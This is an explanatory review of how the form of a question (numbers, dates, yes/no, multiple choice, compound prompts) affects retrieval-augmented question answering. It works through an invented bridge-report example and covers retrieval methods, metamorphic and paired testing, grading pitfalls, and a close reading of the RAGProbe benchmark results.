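# How the form of a question affects retrieval-augmented question answering: numbers, dates, multiple choice and compound questions

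## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question, and what a change of form can alter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, looks for relevant passages, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. This lets the model use material absent from its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. The term dates from 2020. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack.

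People ask for the same fact in different forms. The form of a question covers its wording, the type of answer it calls for (a sentence, a date, a bare number, a letter from a list) and its logical structure. A RAG system may handle one form and fail on another. Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024) tested several forms on five open-source systems in *RAGProbe*. Prompts that joined several questions failed most often, in up to 91 per cent of cases. The form may cause some of these failures, but some surely occur because answering three questions is more work than answering one. Separating the two effects requires looking at how a system gets from question to answer.

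In this invented example, a transport ministry keeps a folder of reports on its bridges. One report contains the sentences "The Marlow Bridge opened on 14 May 1998. It cost 42.5 million euros." Another contains the similar sentences "The Ostrey Bridge opened on 9 October 1996. It cost 38.7 million euros."

### From documents to chunks and vectors

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes a system that works in two phases. It prepares the documents once, then searches them and writes an answer each time it receives a question. Preparation starts with chunking, which means cutting each document into short pieces, or chunks, that the system will store and search. Some systems cut at a fixed length, such as every 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Others cut at sentence or paragraph boundaries, or use a language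 model to mark where the topic shifts.

A chunk that is too small may lack the context to match a question, and one that is too large dilutes the relevant sentence with irrelevant text, according to Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*. In their tests, simple ways of splitting text worked better than splitting by a language model when the system had to find the right document in a collection, but splitting by a language model worked best for finding a passage inside one long book.

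If the bridge reports are cut between the two sentences, one chunk of the Marlow report ends with the opening date and the next begins "It cost 42.5 million euros", without naming the bridge. The matching chunk from the Ostrey report differs only in the figure, so a search for the cost of the Marlow Bridge cannot distinguish the two chunks.

The system next indexes the chunks. For search by meaning, it computes an embedding of each one, a vector often hundreds or thousands of numbers long that places texts of similar meaning close together. Most systems embed each chunk on its own, so the vector for the orphaned sentence about 42.5 million euros doesn't reflect its connection to Marlow. In a remedy Anthropic published in 2024, a language model writes a short introduction to each chunk ("From the report on the Marlow Bridge") before indexing. Anthropic reported 35 to 49 per cent fewer failed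 searches on its own internal benchmark, but *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites an independent evaluation that found only marginal gains. On financial reports, *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) found a gain between these two, with the introductions bringing the right document into the first five results for two or three more questions in every hundred.

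### Ranking the chunks

When a question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it. The older way counts shared words, and its standard formula is BM25, whose theory Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out. In its common form, the score of a chunk $D$ for a question $Q$ is

$$\sum_{q\in Q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_q+0.5}{n_q+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_q\,(k_1+1)}{f_q+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}$$

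where $N$ is the number of chunks, $n_q$ the number that contain the word $q$, $f_q$ the count of $q$ in this chunk, $|D|$ the chunk's length and $L$ the average length. The logarithm rewards rare words. The fraction gives diminishing credit for repeating a word and corrects for length; typical settings are $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$. In a collection of 10,000 chunks, a word found in ten of them ("Marlow", say) gets a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in 2,000 ("opened") gets about 1.6. The bridge's name therefore dominates the ranking. But a chunk that has "inaugurated" where the question has "opened" earns nothing for the match in meaning.

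Dense retrieval ranks chunks by how close their embeddings are to the question's embedding, so it can connect "inaugurated" with "opened". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which established the method for question answering, notes that dense retrieval may represent rare but telling phrases poorly, while BM25 catches them. This is a risk for the ministry's folder, because the sentences about the two bridges mean nearly the same thing and differ in a name and some digits.

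Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the rankings, commonly by reciprocal rank fusion. Each chunk $d$ receives

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is its rank in list $i$. A chunk that comes second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323. One that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, and lands below it. Agreement between the methods counts for more than a single first place.

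Researchers usually measure a retriever by recall@k, but they define it in different ways. *StratRAG* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the gold documents, those known to hold the answer, that appear among the first k results. *RAGSmith* (2025) defines it as the probability that at least one answer-bearing passage appears there. The two definitions agree when a question has one gold passage. If it has two and the retriever finds only one, the score is 0.5 under the first definition and 1 under the second, which makes a large difference for questions that join several requests. Below, recall@k means the share of the needed evidence that appears among the first k results.

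Akarsu and colleagues compared the methods on 23,088 questions about financial reports, all with numerical answers. Recall@5 was 0.644 for BM25, 0.587 for dense retrieval and 0.695 for the hybrid. They attribute BM25's lead over dense retrieval to company names, metric labels and fiscal periods that occur word for word in both question and document. They searched whole documents of about 920 tokens each, so the figures don't reflect any losses from chunking. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list, raised recall@5 to 0.816. In *StratRAG*, which used 200 multi-hop questions (those in which one step needs the result of an earlier step), a dense retriever scored higher than BM25, 0.860 to 0.815, and the hybrid again scored highest, at 0.905.

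When a RAG system fails on some form of question, the cause may be the kind of search it uses rather than retrieval augmentation itself. Major search engines now offer hybrid retrieval as a standard feature, but many simple pipelines still use dense retrieval alone, according to *PILLAR* (2026).

### Writing the answer, and testing the parts separately

The system puts the top k chunks, the question and some instructions into a prompt, and the generator writes the answer. The instructions often specify the answer's format. Akarsu and colleagues told their models: "If the answer is a number, provide just the number." Without such an instruction, a model may answer a question about cost with a correct paragraph that a strict marking program rejects.

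A model may already have the answer to a question about public facts in its parameters, and then a correct reply shows nothing about the search. Kim and colleagues' claim that no generator can make up for a passage the retriever missed is therefore right for private facts but not always for public ones. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines two artificial conditions that testers use to tell whether an answer depends on the search. In the closed-book condition, the model gets the question and no passage. In the oracle condition, it gets the question and only the gold passage, as if the search had been perfect.

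On the bridge question, a closed-book model should fail, because the report is private. It might answer 1832, the year a real Marlow Bridge over the Thames was completed. If the model succeeds in the oracle condition but fails in the full system, the retriever is probably at fault. If it fails even when given the right passage, the problem is in reading, calculation or marking. In the financial test by Akarsu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the reference number for 34.6 per cent of questions with hybrid search and for only 40.3 per cent with the correct document supplied. Better search could have recovered about six percentage points, but most of the failures had some other cause.

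The conditions can also react differently to the same change in a question. With the 7–8-billion-parameter models that Perçin and colleagues tested, spelling mistakes greatly reduced performance in the closed-book condition, but performance mostly recovered when the models had the right passage. Tang and colleagues point out that even in the oracle condition, a model given the gold passage may still answer from memory, and that a firmer test of reading is to remove or contradict the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

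### Systems that plan their own searches

In the pipeline described so far, the designer has fixed the steps as one search followed by one answer. In agentic RAG, the model chooses as it works whether to search, what words to use, which source to search and when to stop. Given a question about both bridges, such a system can search separately for Marlow and Ostrey, which is called decomposition. It can also try other words after a poor result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends agentic RAG for multi-hop or ambiguous questions and a fixed pipeline for simple lookups, largely because agentic RAG is slower. Tang and colleagues cite a system that took 0.35 seconds to answer without searching, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several rounds.

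An agent can in principle fix an awkwardly phrased question, but it first has to detect that the problem lies in the question rather than the collection. An ordinary search tool gives it little help with this. According to *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026), when a tool returns only isolated passages, the model cannot easily distinguish missing knowledge from a badly formulated query. It is hard to tell from published scores how much agents reduce the effect of question form, because researchers still test them mostly on question sets inherited from fixed pipelines and often score only the final answer.

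### Three kinds of change

A variant is a question made from another by a stated change of form. The change can touch three different things.

Some changes of form alter only the wording of a question. If "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" becomes "On what day did the Marlow Bridge enter service?", the passage and the answer stay the same. Other changes alter the format of the answer, as when the questioner wants the date written as 1998-05-14 or the cost as a bare number. Others alter what the system must find or work out. "Did the Marlow Bridge open before 1 June 1998?" adds a comparison, and a question about two bridges needs two passages.

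Changing only a question's wording or format tests only robustness, because the system needs the same evidence and reasoning, so any new failure comes from the form. A variant that changes what the system must find or work out makes the task itself harder, so a higher failure rate is expected. For example, a system that answers single questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will answer both halves of a double question correctly only 64 per cent of the time, even if combining the questions does not confuse it.

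The table puts the bridge facts into six forms and compares each with a plain question about the same fact.

| Form | Question | Expected answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | What is on record about the opening of the Marlow Bridge? | It opened on 14 May 1998. | Wording |
| Number | How many million euros did the Marlow Bridge cost? | 42.5 | Answer format |
| Date | On what date did the Marlow Bridge open? | 14 May 1998 | Answer format |
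| Yes/no with a date condition | Did the Marlow Bridge open before 1 June 1998? | Yes | Work: a comparison of dates |
| Multiple choice | When did the Marlow Bridge open? A) 9 October 1996 B) 14 May 1998 C) 15 April 1998 D) 14 May 1989 | B | Answer format, plus a list of candidates |
| Compound | When did the Marlow Bridge open, and what did the Ostrey Bridge cost? | 14 May 1998; 38.7 million euros | Work: two passages to find |

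### Where each form can break the pipeline

The open question is loosely worded, so any chunk about the Marlow Bridge could match it, including chunks about its paint or traffic. If the generator then answers "in the spring of 1998", someone has to decide whether that counts as correct.

In the number question, the words "million euros" match both reports equally well, and only the name identifies the right one. If chunking has separated the name from the figure, the retriever may return the Ostrey cost instead, or return both and leave the generator to choose between them. A correct answer can still be marked wrong because "€42,500,000" and "42.5" are different strings. The date question has the same risks, and the generator may also answer only "1998" when the questioner wanted the day.

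The yes/no question brings in a date that the right passage does not contain. BM25 will give a higher score to any chunk containing "June" and "1998", such as a notice about roadworks that month. The generator then has to compare two dates. The form can also hide a retrieval failure. A system that wrongly retrieves the report on the Ostrey Bridge, which opened in 1996, will also answer "yes" and be marked correct.

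Retrieval for a multiple-choice question depends heavily on whether the search includes the options. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, left them out, reasoning that real medical questions come without options, and called this question-only retrieval. The pipeline in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) instead joins the question to all four options before searching. In the bridge example, option A would then retrieve the Ostrey report, while option B would help find the right one, so the net effect is unclear. A related result suggests that wrong details can hurt retrieval. When Akarsu and colleagues had a model invent a plausible answer and searched with that text, recall@5 fell from 0.587 to 0.544, which they attributed to made-up figures. After the search,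 the generator must still match the date to an option letter, and a blind guess is right one time in four.

The compound question is especially hard for dense retrieval, because a single vector has to represent two requests. The top results may all concern Marlow, with the Ostrey cost just below the cut-off. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for a given vector length, some combinations of documents can never be returned together as the top k, whatever the question. The proof covers systems with one vector per text and does not identify which kinds of combination are impossible to return, so it cannot show that any particular pair of bridges is a problem. An agent that searches once per bridge avoids putting both requests in one vector. Even with both passages in the prompt, the generator may answer only the half about Marlow.

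## How question variants are made and how failures are scored

Researchers can write six forms of a question about one bridge by hand, but to test thousands of facts they need a procedure for producing the variants and a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. A fault in either can be mistaken for a fault in the RAG system.

### Changing questions by rule

Software testers often don't know the right output of a program in advance, but they know how the output should change when they change the input. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. Testers call a rule of this sort a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

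$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow\mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

where $f$ is the system and the $x$ are its inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ but the outputs do not satisfy $\mathcal{R}_o$, the test has found a violation. For a folder of private reports this saves a lot of work, because nobody has to write out the correct answers.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers. Four of them bear directly on question form:

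| Change | Expected effect on the answer | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | None | "What did the Marlow Bridge cost?" becomes "What was the price of the Marlow Bridge?" |
| Join two questions | The system answers both | "When did the Marlow Bridge open, and what did the Ostrey Bridge cost?" |
| Turn a question and its answer into a yes/no question | Consistent with the first answer | After "14 May 1998": "Did the Marlow Bridge open on 14 May 1998?" |
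| Swap "before" and "after" | It changes | "Which bridge opened before 1997?" becomes "Which bridge opened after 1997?" |

They then ran 36 of the 191 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model. The joining, yes/no and before/after relations were not among the 36. The models violated the relation in 18 per cent of about 560,000 tests, and in 12 per cent of the question-answering tests, where the prompt included the passage.

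Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found that only 62 per cent were real errors by the model. Bad rewrites were the most common cause of the false alarms. For example, a rule meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". The method also misses errors. In 27 per cent of the tests, the model got the original question wrong but still satisfied the relation, often because it made a similar mistake on the variant.

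*MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea early to vector matching, the comparison of embeddings that dense retrieval relies on. Each test case has three sentences. The base sentence could be "The Marlow Bridge opened on 14 May 1998". The positive sentence has the same meaning in other words ("Traffic first crossed the Marlow Bridge on 14 May 1998"), and the negative sentence is a near-copy with a different meaning ("The Marlow Bridge opened on 14 May 1989"). The base sentence's embedding should be closer to the positive sentence's embedding than to the negative's.

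They built 40,000 such triplets using eight relations, including swapping words, adding a negation and changing a number, and tested 203 combinations of embedding model and distance measure. When the negative came from an unrelated triplet, 177 combinations chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. When the negative was a near-copy, the best combination scored 41.51 per cent and 120 scored below 20 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the embeddings were evidently tracking shared words more than shared meaning. The triplets are built to provoke this error, so the figures don't show how often ordinary searches go wrong. The embedding models also date from 2023 or earlier. Models that read both sentences together, as a reranker does, did much better, scoring up to 89 per cent.

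A tester can also edit the documents instead of the question, as Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) did on five datasets in *When Knowledge Changes*. For example, if the tester corrects the cost in the Marlow report, the answer should change to match, and if the tester deletes the report, the system should say that it can't answer. The systems in the study violated expected relations like these in 4.9 to 10.2 per cent of cases. These tests don't measure sensitivity to question form, but they can show that a system ignores its documents, which rewording the question may not.

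### Writing questions to a specification

Other researchers have a language model write new questions to a specification. RAGProbe does this from a list of question types. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, published 895 questions that vary in eight attributes: answer type, requested length, whether the user begins with a premise about themselves, phrasing, closeness to the document's wording, politeness, spelling, and the kind of person asking. For each question, a tool picks one category per attribute at random, chooses a web page and tells Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a question and answer that fit. A specification of "factual, concise, keyword query, severe mistakes" might produce "marlo brige openning date just date".

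Teams answered the questions in a 2025 competition in which everyone used the same generator, Falcon3-10B. From their scores, Carmel and colleagues estimated how hard each question was with item response theory, a method from exam design. It models the probability that a system answers correctly as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's skill, $b$ the question's difficulty and $a$ how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. A higher $b$ means a harder question. In one passage Carmel and colleagues label the lowest values as the hardest, but this contradicts the formula and the correlation of −0.97 that they report between $b$ and the average score.

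Questions that needed two documents had an average difficulty of 0.09, compared with −1.08 for those that needed one. The two-document questions were comparisons ("Who is older?") and questions about two aspects of one subject, which need more work whatever their form. Yes/no questions also looked harder, and Carmel and colleagues think this is because documents seldom state the yes or no outright. So did requests for concise answers, keyword queries, misspelt questions, and questions worded unlike the document. But most differences between categories were not statistically significant, so these results are tentative.

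Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, used the same tool to find out how finely to divide questions into categories. Their 5,872 questions vary in complexity, answer type and closeness of wording, and they split each dimension into two, four and eight categories. A split is useful if a system's scores differ across its categories, which they measured by the standard deviation. For complexity, the standard deviation rose from 0.007 with two categories to 0.053 with eight, so a benchmark that only separates simple questions from complex ones would miss most of the differences. For answer type and wording, it was highest with four categories.

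Wording had a large effect on the search. In an experiment with 1,000 questions, Fensore and colleagues tested each combination of wording and complexity. Mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right document ranks nearer the top) was 0.557 when the question used the document's vocabulary and 0.201 when it used distant vocabulary. Their retriever was BM25, which counts shared words, so the drop might be smaller with a dense or hybrid retriever. With distant wording, simple and complex questions got the same answer score, presumably because the search had already failed.

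Fensore and colleagues' ranking of answer scores is more surprising. Comparisons of concepts scored highest, at 0.766, while questions asking for a phrase from the document (0.619) or an entity (0.636) scored near the bottom. In LiveRAG, by contrast, comparisons were among the hardest questions. The difference is probably due to the measure Fensore and colleagues used, which scored each answer by how close its embedding was to that of the reference answer. A correct full sentence may score poorly against a two-word reference, and a long, on-topic comparison may score well even if its facts are wrong.

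### Asking for the same fact in each form

In both sets, each category holds different questions about different documents. If the yes/no questions happen to come from more obscure web pages, they will look harder than they are. Fensore and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own test. They did not hold the other two dimensions fixed while varying one, so a batch of complex questions may also have had more distant wording. To attribute a difference in difficulty to the form, a tester has to use a paired design, which asks for the same facts from the same documents in every form.

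A tester might take 100 facts from the ministry's reports and ask for each one twice, once as an open question and once as a request for only the number.

| | Number form right | Number form wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open form right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Open form wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent on each form. Accuracy on all forms at once, the share of facts the system gets right in every form, is 65 per cent. The flip rate, the share it gets right in one form and wrong in another, is 30 per cent. A tester who reported only accuracy per form would wrongly conclude that the form doesn't matter.

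Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the arithmetic. If $R$ is the share with both forms right, $D$ the share with both wrong and $U$ the share with exactly one right, then

$$R+D+U=1,\qquad \bar{A}=R+\frac{U}{2}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy of the two forms. In the example, 65 + 15 = 80. When both forms score 80 per cent, $R$ can be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and only pairing shows where. Jiang and Zhai's own results include a case much like the invented one. They gave GPT-5-mini puzzles about who stands in front of whom, then reworded some statements ("Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy"). The model scored 70.0 per cent on one version and 72.0 per cent on the other, but it solved only 54.6 per cent in both and flipped on 32.9 per cent. These puzzles involve no retrieval.

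A model can flip often between two forms even when neither is harder. McNemar's test, which Jiang and Zhai use, checks for a difference in difficulty by comparing the flips in each direction. If $b$ facts are right only in the first form and $c$ only in the second, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. For the bridge facts it is zero. With 25 flips one way and 5 the other it would be 13.3, enough to conclude that one form is harder. GPT-5-mini had 278 flips one way and 314 the other, which gives 2.2, so neither version was reliably harder even though the model was unstable between them.

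Some of this instability is unrelated to form, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Two independent attempts at 80 per cent accuracy would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, of facts, so the 30 flips in the example could all be noise. A tester can check by asking the unchanged question twice and subtracting those flips. Cho and colleagues reran every violation nine more times. Only 28 per cent appeared in all ten runs, and about 38 per cent appeared in half the runs or fewer.

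Some published figures count flips in one direction only. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked questions with a year ("in 2019") and then with a relative date ("5 years ago"). Llama 3.1 8B got 26.3 per cent right in the original form and 13.2 per cent right in both, which they report as a decrease of 50 per cent. That measure cannot rise, because it leaves out the questions the model got right only in the new form. For the bridge facts, it would show a fall of 19 per cent, from 80 to 65, even though the two forms are equally hard.

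Both paired measures also depend on the number of variants. If a system gets each form right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both of two forms right for 90 per cent of facts, but all of five forms right for only 77 per cent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote five versions of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the originals correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3 per cent. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked exam questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, a small model, got 76.7 per cent right in at least one form and 12.1 per cent right in all four. The first figure probably overstates what the model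 knows, because guessing gets about half of the true/false questions right.

The definition of a flip varies too. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical image models, a question counts as flipped if any rewording changes the model's yes-or-no answer, so a question with more rewordings has more chances to flip. A low flip rate may only mean that a system repeats its mistakes. Among the small models in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers to medical questions but the least accurate, with accuracy of 33.0 to 43.5 per cent.

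A compound question is more work than a single one, so the fair comparison is with its parts. If the system reliably gives the correct Marlow date and Ostrey cost when asked for each separately, then a failure on the compound question comes from joining the two questions.

### When the grading is wrong

All these figures are reliable only if the grader can recognise a correct answer. Graders usually handle numbers written in different ways, such as "42,500,000" and "42.5 million", by removing currency signs and separators, converting both answers to plain numbers and comparing their values, perhaps allowing a 1 per cent difference for rounding. That allowance can't extend to years, because 1989 is within half a per cent of 1998 and would be marked correct. The dates "14 May 1998" and "1998-05-14" are the same day, but "04/05/1998" means 4 May in London and 5 April in New York.

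A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, but it would also accept "either 14 May 1998 or 9 October 1996". Wallat and colleagues compared several automatic rules with human judgements and reported the rule that agreed best for each task. The choice of rule can reverse a finding. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that behaved consistently seemed to do worse on the hardest questions under fuzzy string matching, but did 9 to 16 points better under a rule that counted overlapping words.

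Answers to list and compound questions can be partly correct. LiveRAG's score is the harmonic mean of the share of the reference answer that the system covered and the share of the system's answer that was relevant. If the system gives the Marlow date but omits the Ostrey cost, coverage is 0.5 and relevance is 1, for a score of 0.67. Calculating a flip rate requires marking each answer as right or wrong, so someone has to choose a threshold. This answer passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.7.

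Many testers now use LLM judges, language models that decide whether an answer matches the reference. Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human graders on 95.33 per cent of a sample of 200 answers. Even with agreement this high, judging errors can inflate flip rates. If a judge errs on 4.67 per cent of answers, independently each time, a system that is always right in both forms will still appear to flip on 2 × 0.0467 × 0.9533, or 8.9 per cent, of facts. A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges that had to choose the better of two answers changed their choice about 14 per cent of the time when asked again. In *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a judge flagged 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs of RAG systems, or 30 per cent, but only 80.6 per cent of its flags were correct,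 so the confirmed failure rate was about 24 per cent.

Sometimes the question is faulty. A LiveRAG reference answer comes from one or two web pages, and another page in the collection may hold a better answer or contradict it. Carmel and colleagues removed problem items by hand but warn that some correct answers may still be marked wrong. Human annotators who checked the 2026 hierarchical set found 98.2 per cent of the reference answers acceptable, but they agreed on a question's fine category only 28.6 per cent of the time. A low score for one narrow category may therefore be weak evidence about that type of question.

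Rewriting questions adds errors. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of their triplets, and 86.5 per cent met the design. Gu and Chen had only 350 original questions, so they could read them all and audit the rewritten versions by hand. Liu and colleagues had 142,104 variants and could check only a sample. Annotators found that 97.83 per cent of the sampled rewrites kept the meaning of the original but only 91.67 per cent kept its answer. If a tester paired each original with one such rewrite, a system that made no mistakes would appear to flip on about 8 per cent of facts.

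## Failure rates by question type in complete systems

In September 2024, Sivasothy and colleagues published a test of five complete RAG systems on six forms of question. The systems failed on 29 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 91 per cent of prompts that joined questions about different documents, with the other forms in between. The models are now old, so these figures don't describe current systems. The test method still matters because it determines how much of each failure rate the form of the question can explain.

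### How RAGProbe writes and marks its questions

Sivasothy and colleagues took numbers, dates and multiple choice from earlier papers on question answering. They took the two kinds of compound question, and questions that no document answers, from a 2024 list of seven ways RAG systems fail. For each question type they filled in a schema with six entries: how to sample documents, how to split them into chunks, how to sample the chunks, the prompt for the model that writes the questions, whether that prompt contains worked examples, and the marking criteria.

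To write a number question, RAGProbe splits a random document at line breaks into chunks of up to 3,000 characters that overlap by 150. It gives GPT-4 a random chunk that contains a number, along with one worked example, and GPT-4 returns a question and a reference answer. For the other question forms, RAGProbe changes a few entries of the schema.

| Form | Source of each question | Example | Reference answer |
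|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One chunk that contains a number | What was the total attendance for the 1982 World Series? | 384,570 |
| Date or time | One chunk that contains a date or time | When was the National Insurance Scheme introduced in Jamaica? | 1966 |
| Multiple choice | Any one chunk | Which nation hosted the 2014 Winter Paralympics? (four countries to choose from) | C |
| Compound, one document | Three chunks of the same document | Three questions about a study of how languages combine sounds | Three answers |
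| Compound, several documents | Three chunks from different documents | Questions about an Olympic host town, an album and baseball | Three answers |
| Unanswerable | The whole collection, chunk by chunk | Explain quantum mechanics? | The system doesn't know |

A language model then marks each reply against the reference answer on correctness, relevance, completeness and consistency. A reply that falls short on any one of these counts as a failure, so a reply can fail for giving the right fact with the wrong amount of detail. For unanswerable questions, the reply must state that the system doesn't know, without going on to answer or giving any information about the subject, so "The documents don't cover this, but in general..." is a failure. Sivasothy and colleagues don't report how often the model's marks agreed with people's.

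The documents came from three public datasets: scientific papers (Qasper), Wikipedia pages (Google Natural Questions) and web pages (MS MARCO). Ten documents from each dataset gave 30 questions per form, or 180 in all.

### Five systems from GitHub

The systems were open-source projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub that let a user upload documents without changing any code. Six projects qualified, and Sivasothy and colleagues got five running. They left every system on its default settings, so each used its own generator, embedding model and chunking method. The table gives the percentage of the 30 questions that each system failed.

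| System | Generator | Number | Date | Multiple choice | Compound, one document | Compound, several documents | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quivr | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 20 | 17 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Danswer | GPT-3.5 Turbo (16k) | 43 | 30 | 17 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Ragflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 43 | 27 | 80 | 97 | 80 |
| Verba | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 43 | 30 | 17 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
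| Rag-stack | GPT4All-J | 73 | 77 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| All five | | 45 | 40 | 29 | 78 | 91 | 65 |

Quivr and Ragflow used the same generator and embedding model (text-embedding-ada-002), yet Quivr failed on 17 per cent of number questions and Ragflow on 50 per cent. Differences in chunking, prompts and other defaults evidently had a large effect. Quivr failed on at most a fifth of the single questions but on every compound prompt. Such a sharp increase suggests a mechanical cause, perhaps a setting that limits how much text reaches the generator, but Sivasothy and colleagues tested the systems as black boxes and did not trace the cause.

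The systems' failure rates differed most on unanswerable questions. Danswer failed on all 30, and the researchers found from its replies that it had answered from what its model learned in training. Quivr, which used a closely related model, failed on 17 per cent. Whether a system reports that its documents contain no answer probably depends more on its instructions than on its ability. It is debatable whether answering from general knowledge is a failure, since someone who asks about quantum mechanics may welcome such an answer.

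Sivasothy and colleagues warn against ranking the five systems because they use different models, and this difference also affects the averages. Rag-stack ran a small local model and failed on 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions, close to the 75 per cent expected from blind guessing. Without Rag-stack, the average failure rate falls to 38 per cent for numbers, 31 per cent for dates and 19 per cent for multiple choice, but only to 89 per cent for compound prompts across documents. The order of the question types by failure rate stays the same.

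### How much of the difference comes from the form

RAGProbe tests each question form on different facts from different chunks, so the comparison between forms is not paired. For example, the World Series attendance does not appear as both a number question and a multiple-choice question. Number questions produced 68 failures in 150 replies and date questions produced 60, a difference of only eight. The 150 replies for each form come from 30 questions, each put to five systems, so one bad question that all five systems fail adds 3.3 percentage points to the failure rate for its form.

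The figures for single systems are even less precise. Five failures in 30 questions is 17 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 34 per cent. Before the main test, Sivasothy and colleagues tried one question of each form by hand, and Danswer answered the one-document compound question correctly. In the main test, it failed on 70 per cent of the generated questions of that form.

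The gap between single and compound questions is much too wide to be noise. Much of it arises because compound prompts have more parts to get right. If three independent parts each failed 40 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of prompts would fail. Faulty questions also widen the gap. Sivasothy and colleagues' example of the cross-document form asks where the 1924 Winter Olympics took place, then "Who produced track 3 of the album?", then who first joined baseball's 50 home run club. The model that generated the second question had a chunk about one album, but the system under test had to search a collection without being told which album was meant. A compound prompt is more vulnerable to this fault than a single question because it fails if any part is unanswerable. If 5 per cent of single questions had this fault, about 14 per cent of three-part prompts would.

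The three questions are also unrelated. A person might ask for the opening date of one bridge and the cost of another in a single question, but few people would type the album question. The 91 per cent therefore measures how 2024 systems handled a deliberately awkward prompt, and they may have failed less often on the compound questions that people do ask.

The study has no closed-book condition, in which the model answers without documents, and many of the facts are public. GPT-4 could probably have named the host of the 2014 Winter Paralympics from its training data alone. Some of the passes may therefore not reflect successful retrieval, especially in multiple choice, where lucky guesses also help. The study also has no oracle condition, in which the model is given the correct passages, so retrieval failures can't be separated from generation failures. In the one failed reply printed in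 full, a system asked for a book's ISBN said that its context did not contain it. That looks like a retrieval failure, but one example can't show how common the pattern was. Sivasothy and colleagues suggest a remedy for each form, such as a better embedding model for numbers and dates and query rewriting for compound questions, but they took these from other papers and did not test them.

### The comparison with RAGAS, and the two versions

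Sivasothy and colleagues also ran the five systems on 180 questions from RAGAS, a toolkit that writes test questions from documents without following set forms. The systems failed on 37 per cent of the RAGAS questions for Qasper, 37 per cent for Natural Questions and 42 per cent for MS MARCO. On RAGProbe's questions, they failed 60, 53 and 62 per cent of the time. Sivasothy and colleagues count the higher rates as a success for RAGProbe, because a testing tool is meant to find more failures.

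As the table above shows, RAGProbe's extra failures all come from its compound and unanswerable questions. The five systems failed on 38 per cent of its number, date and multiple-choice questions taken together, and on an average of 39 per cent of the RAGAS questions. These results give no sign that questions asking for a number, a date or a letter were harder for the systems than ordinary ones.

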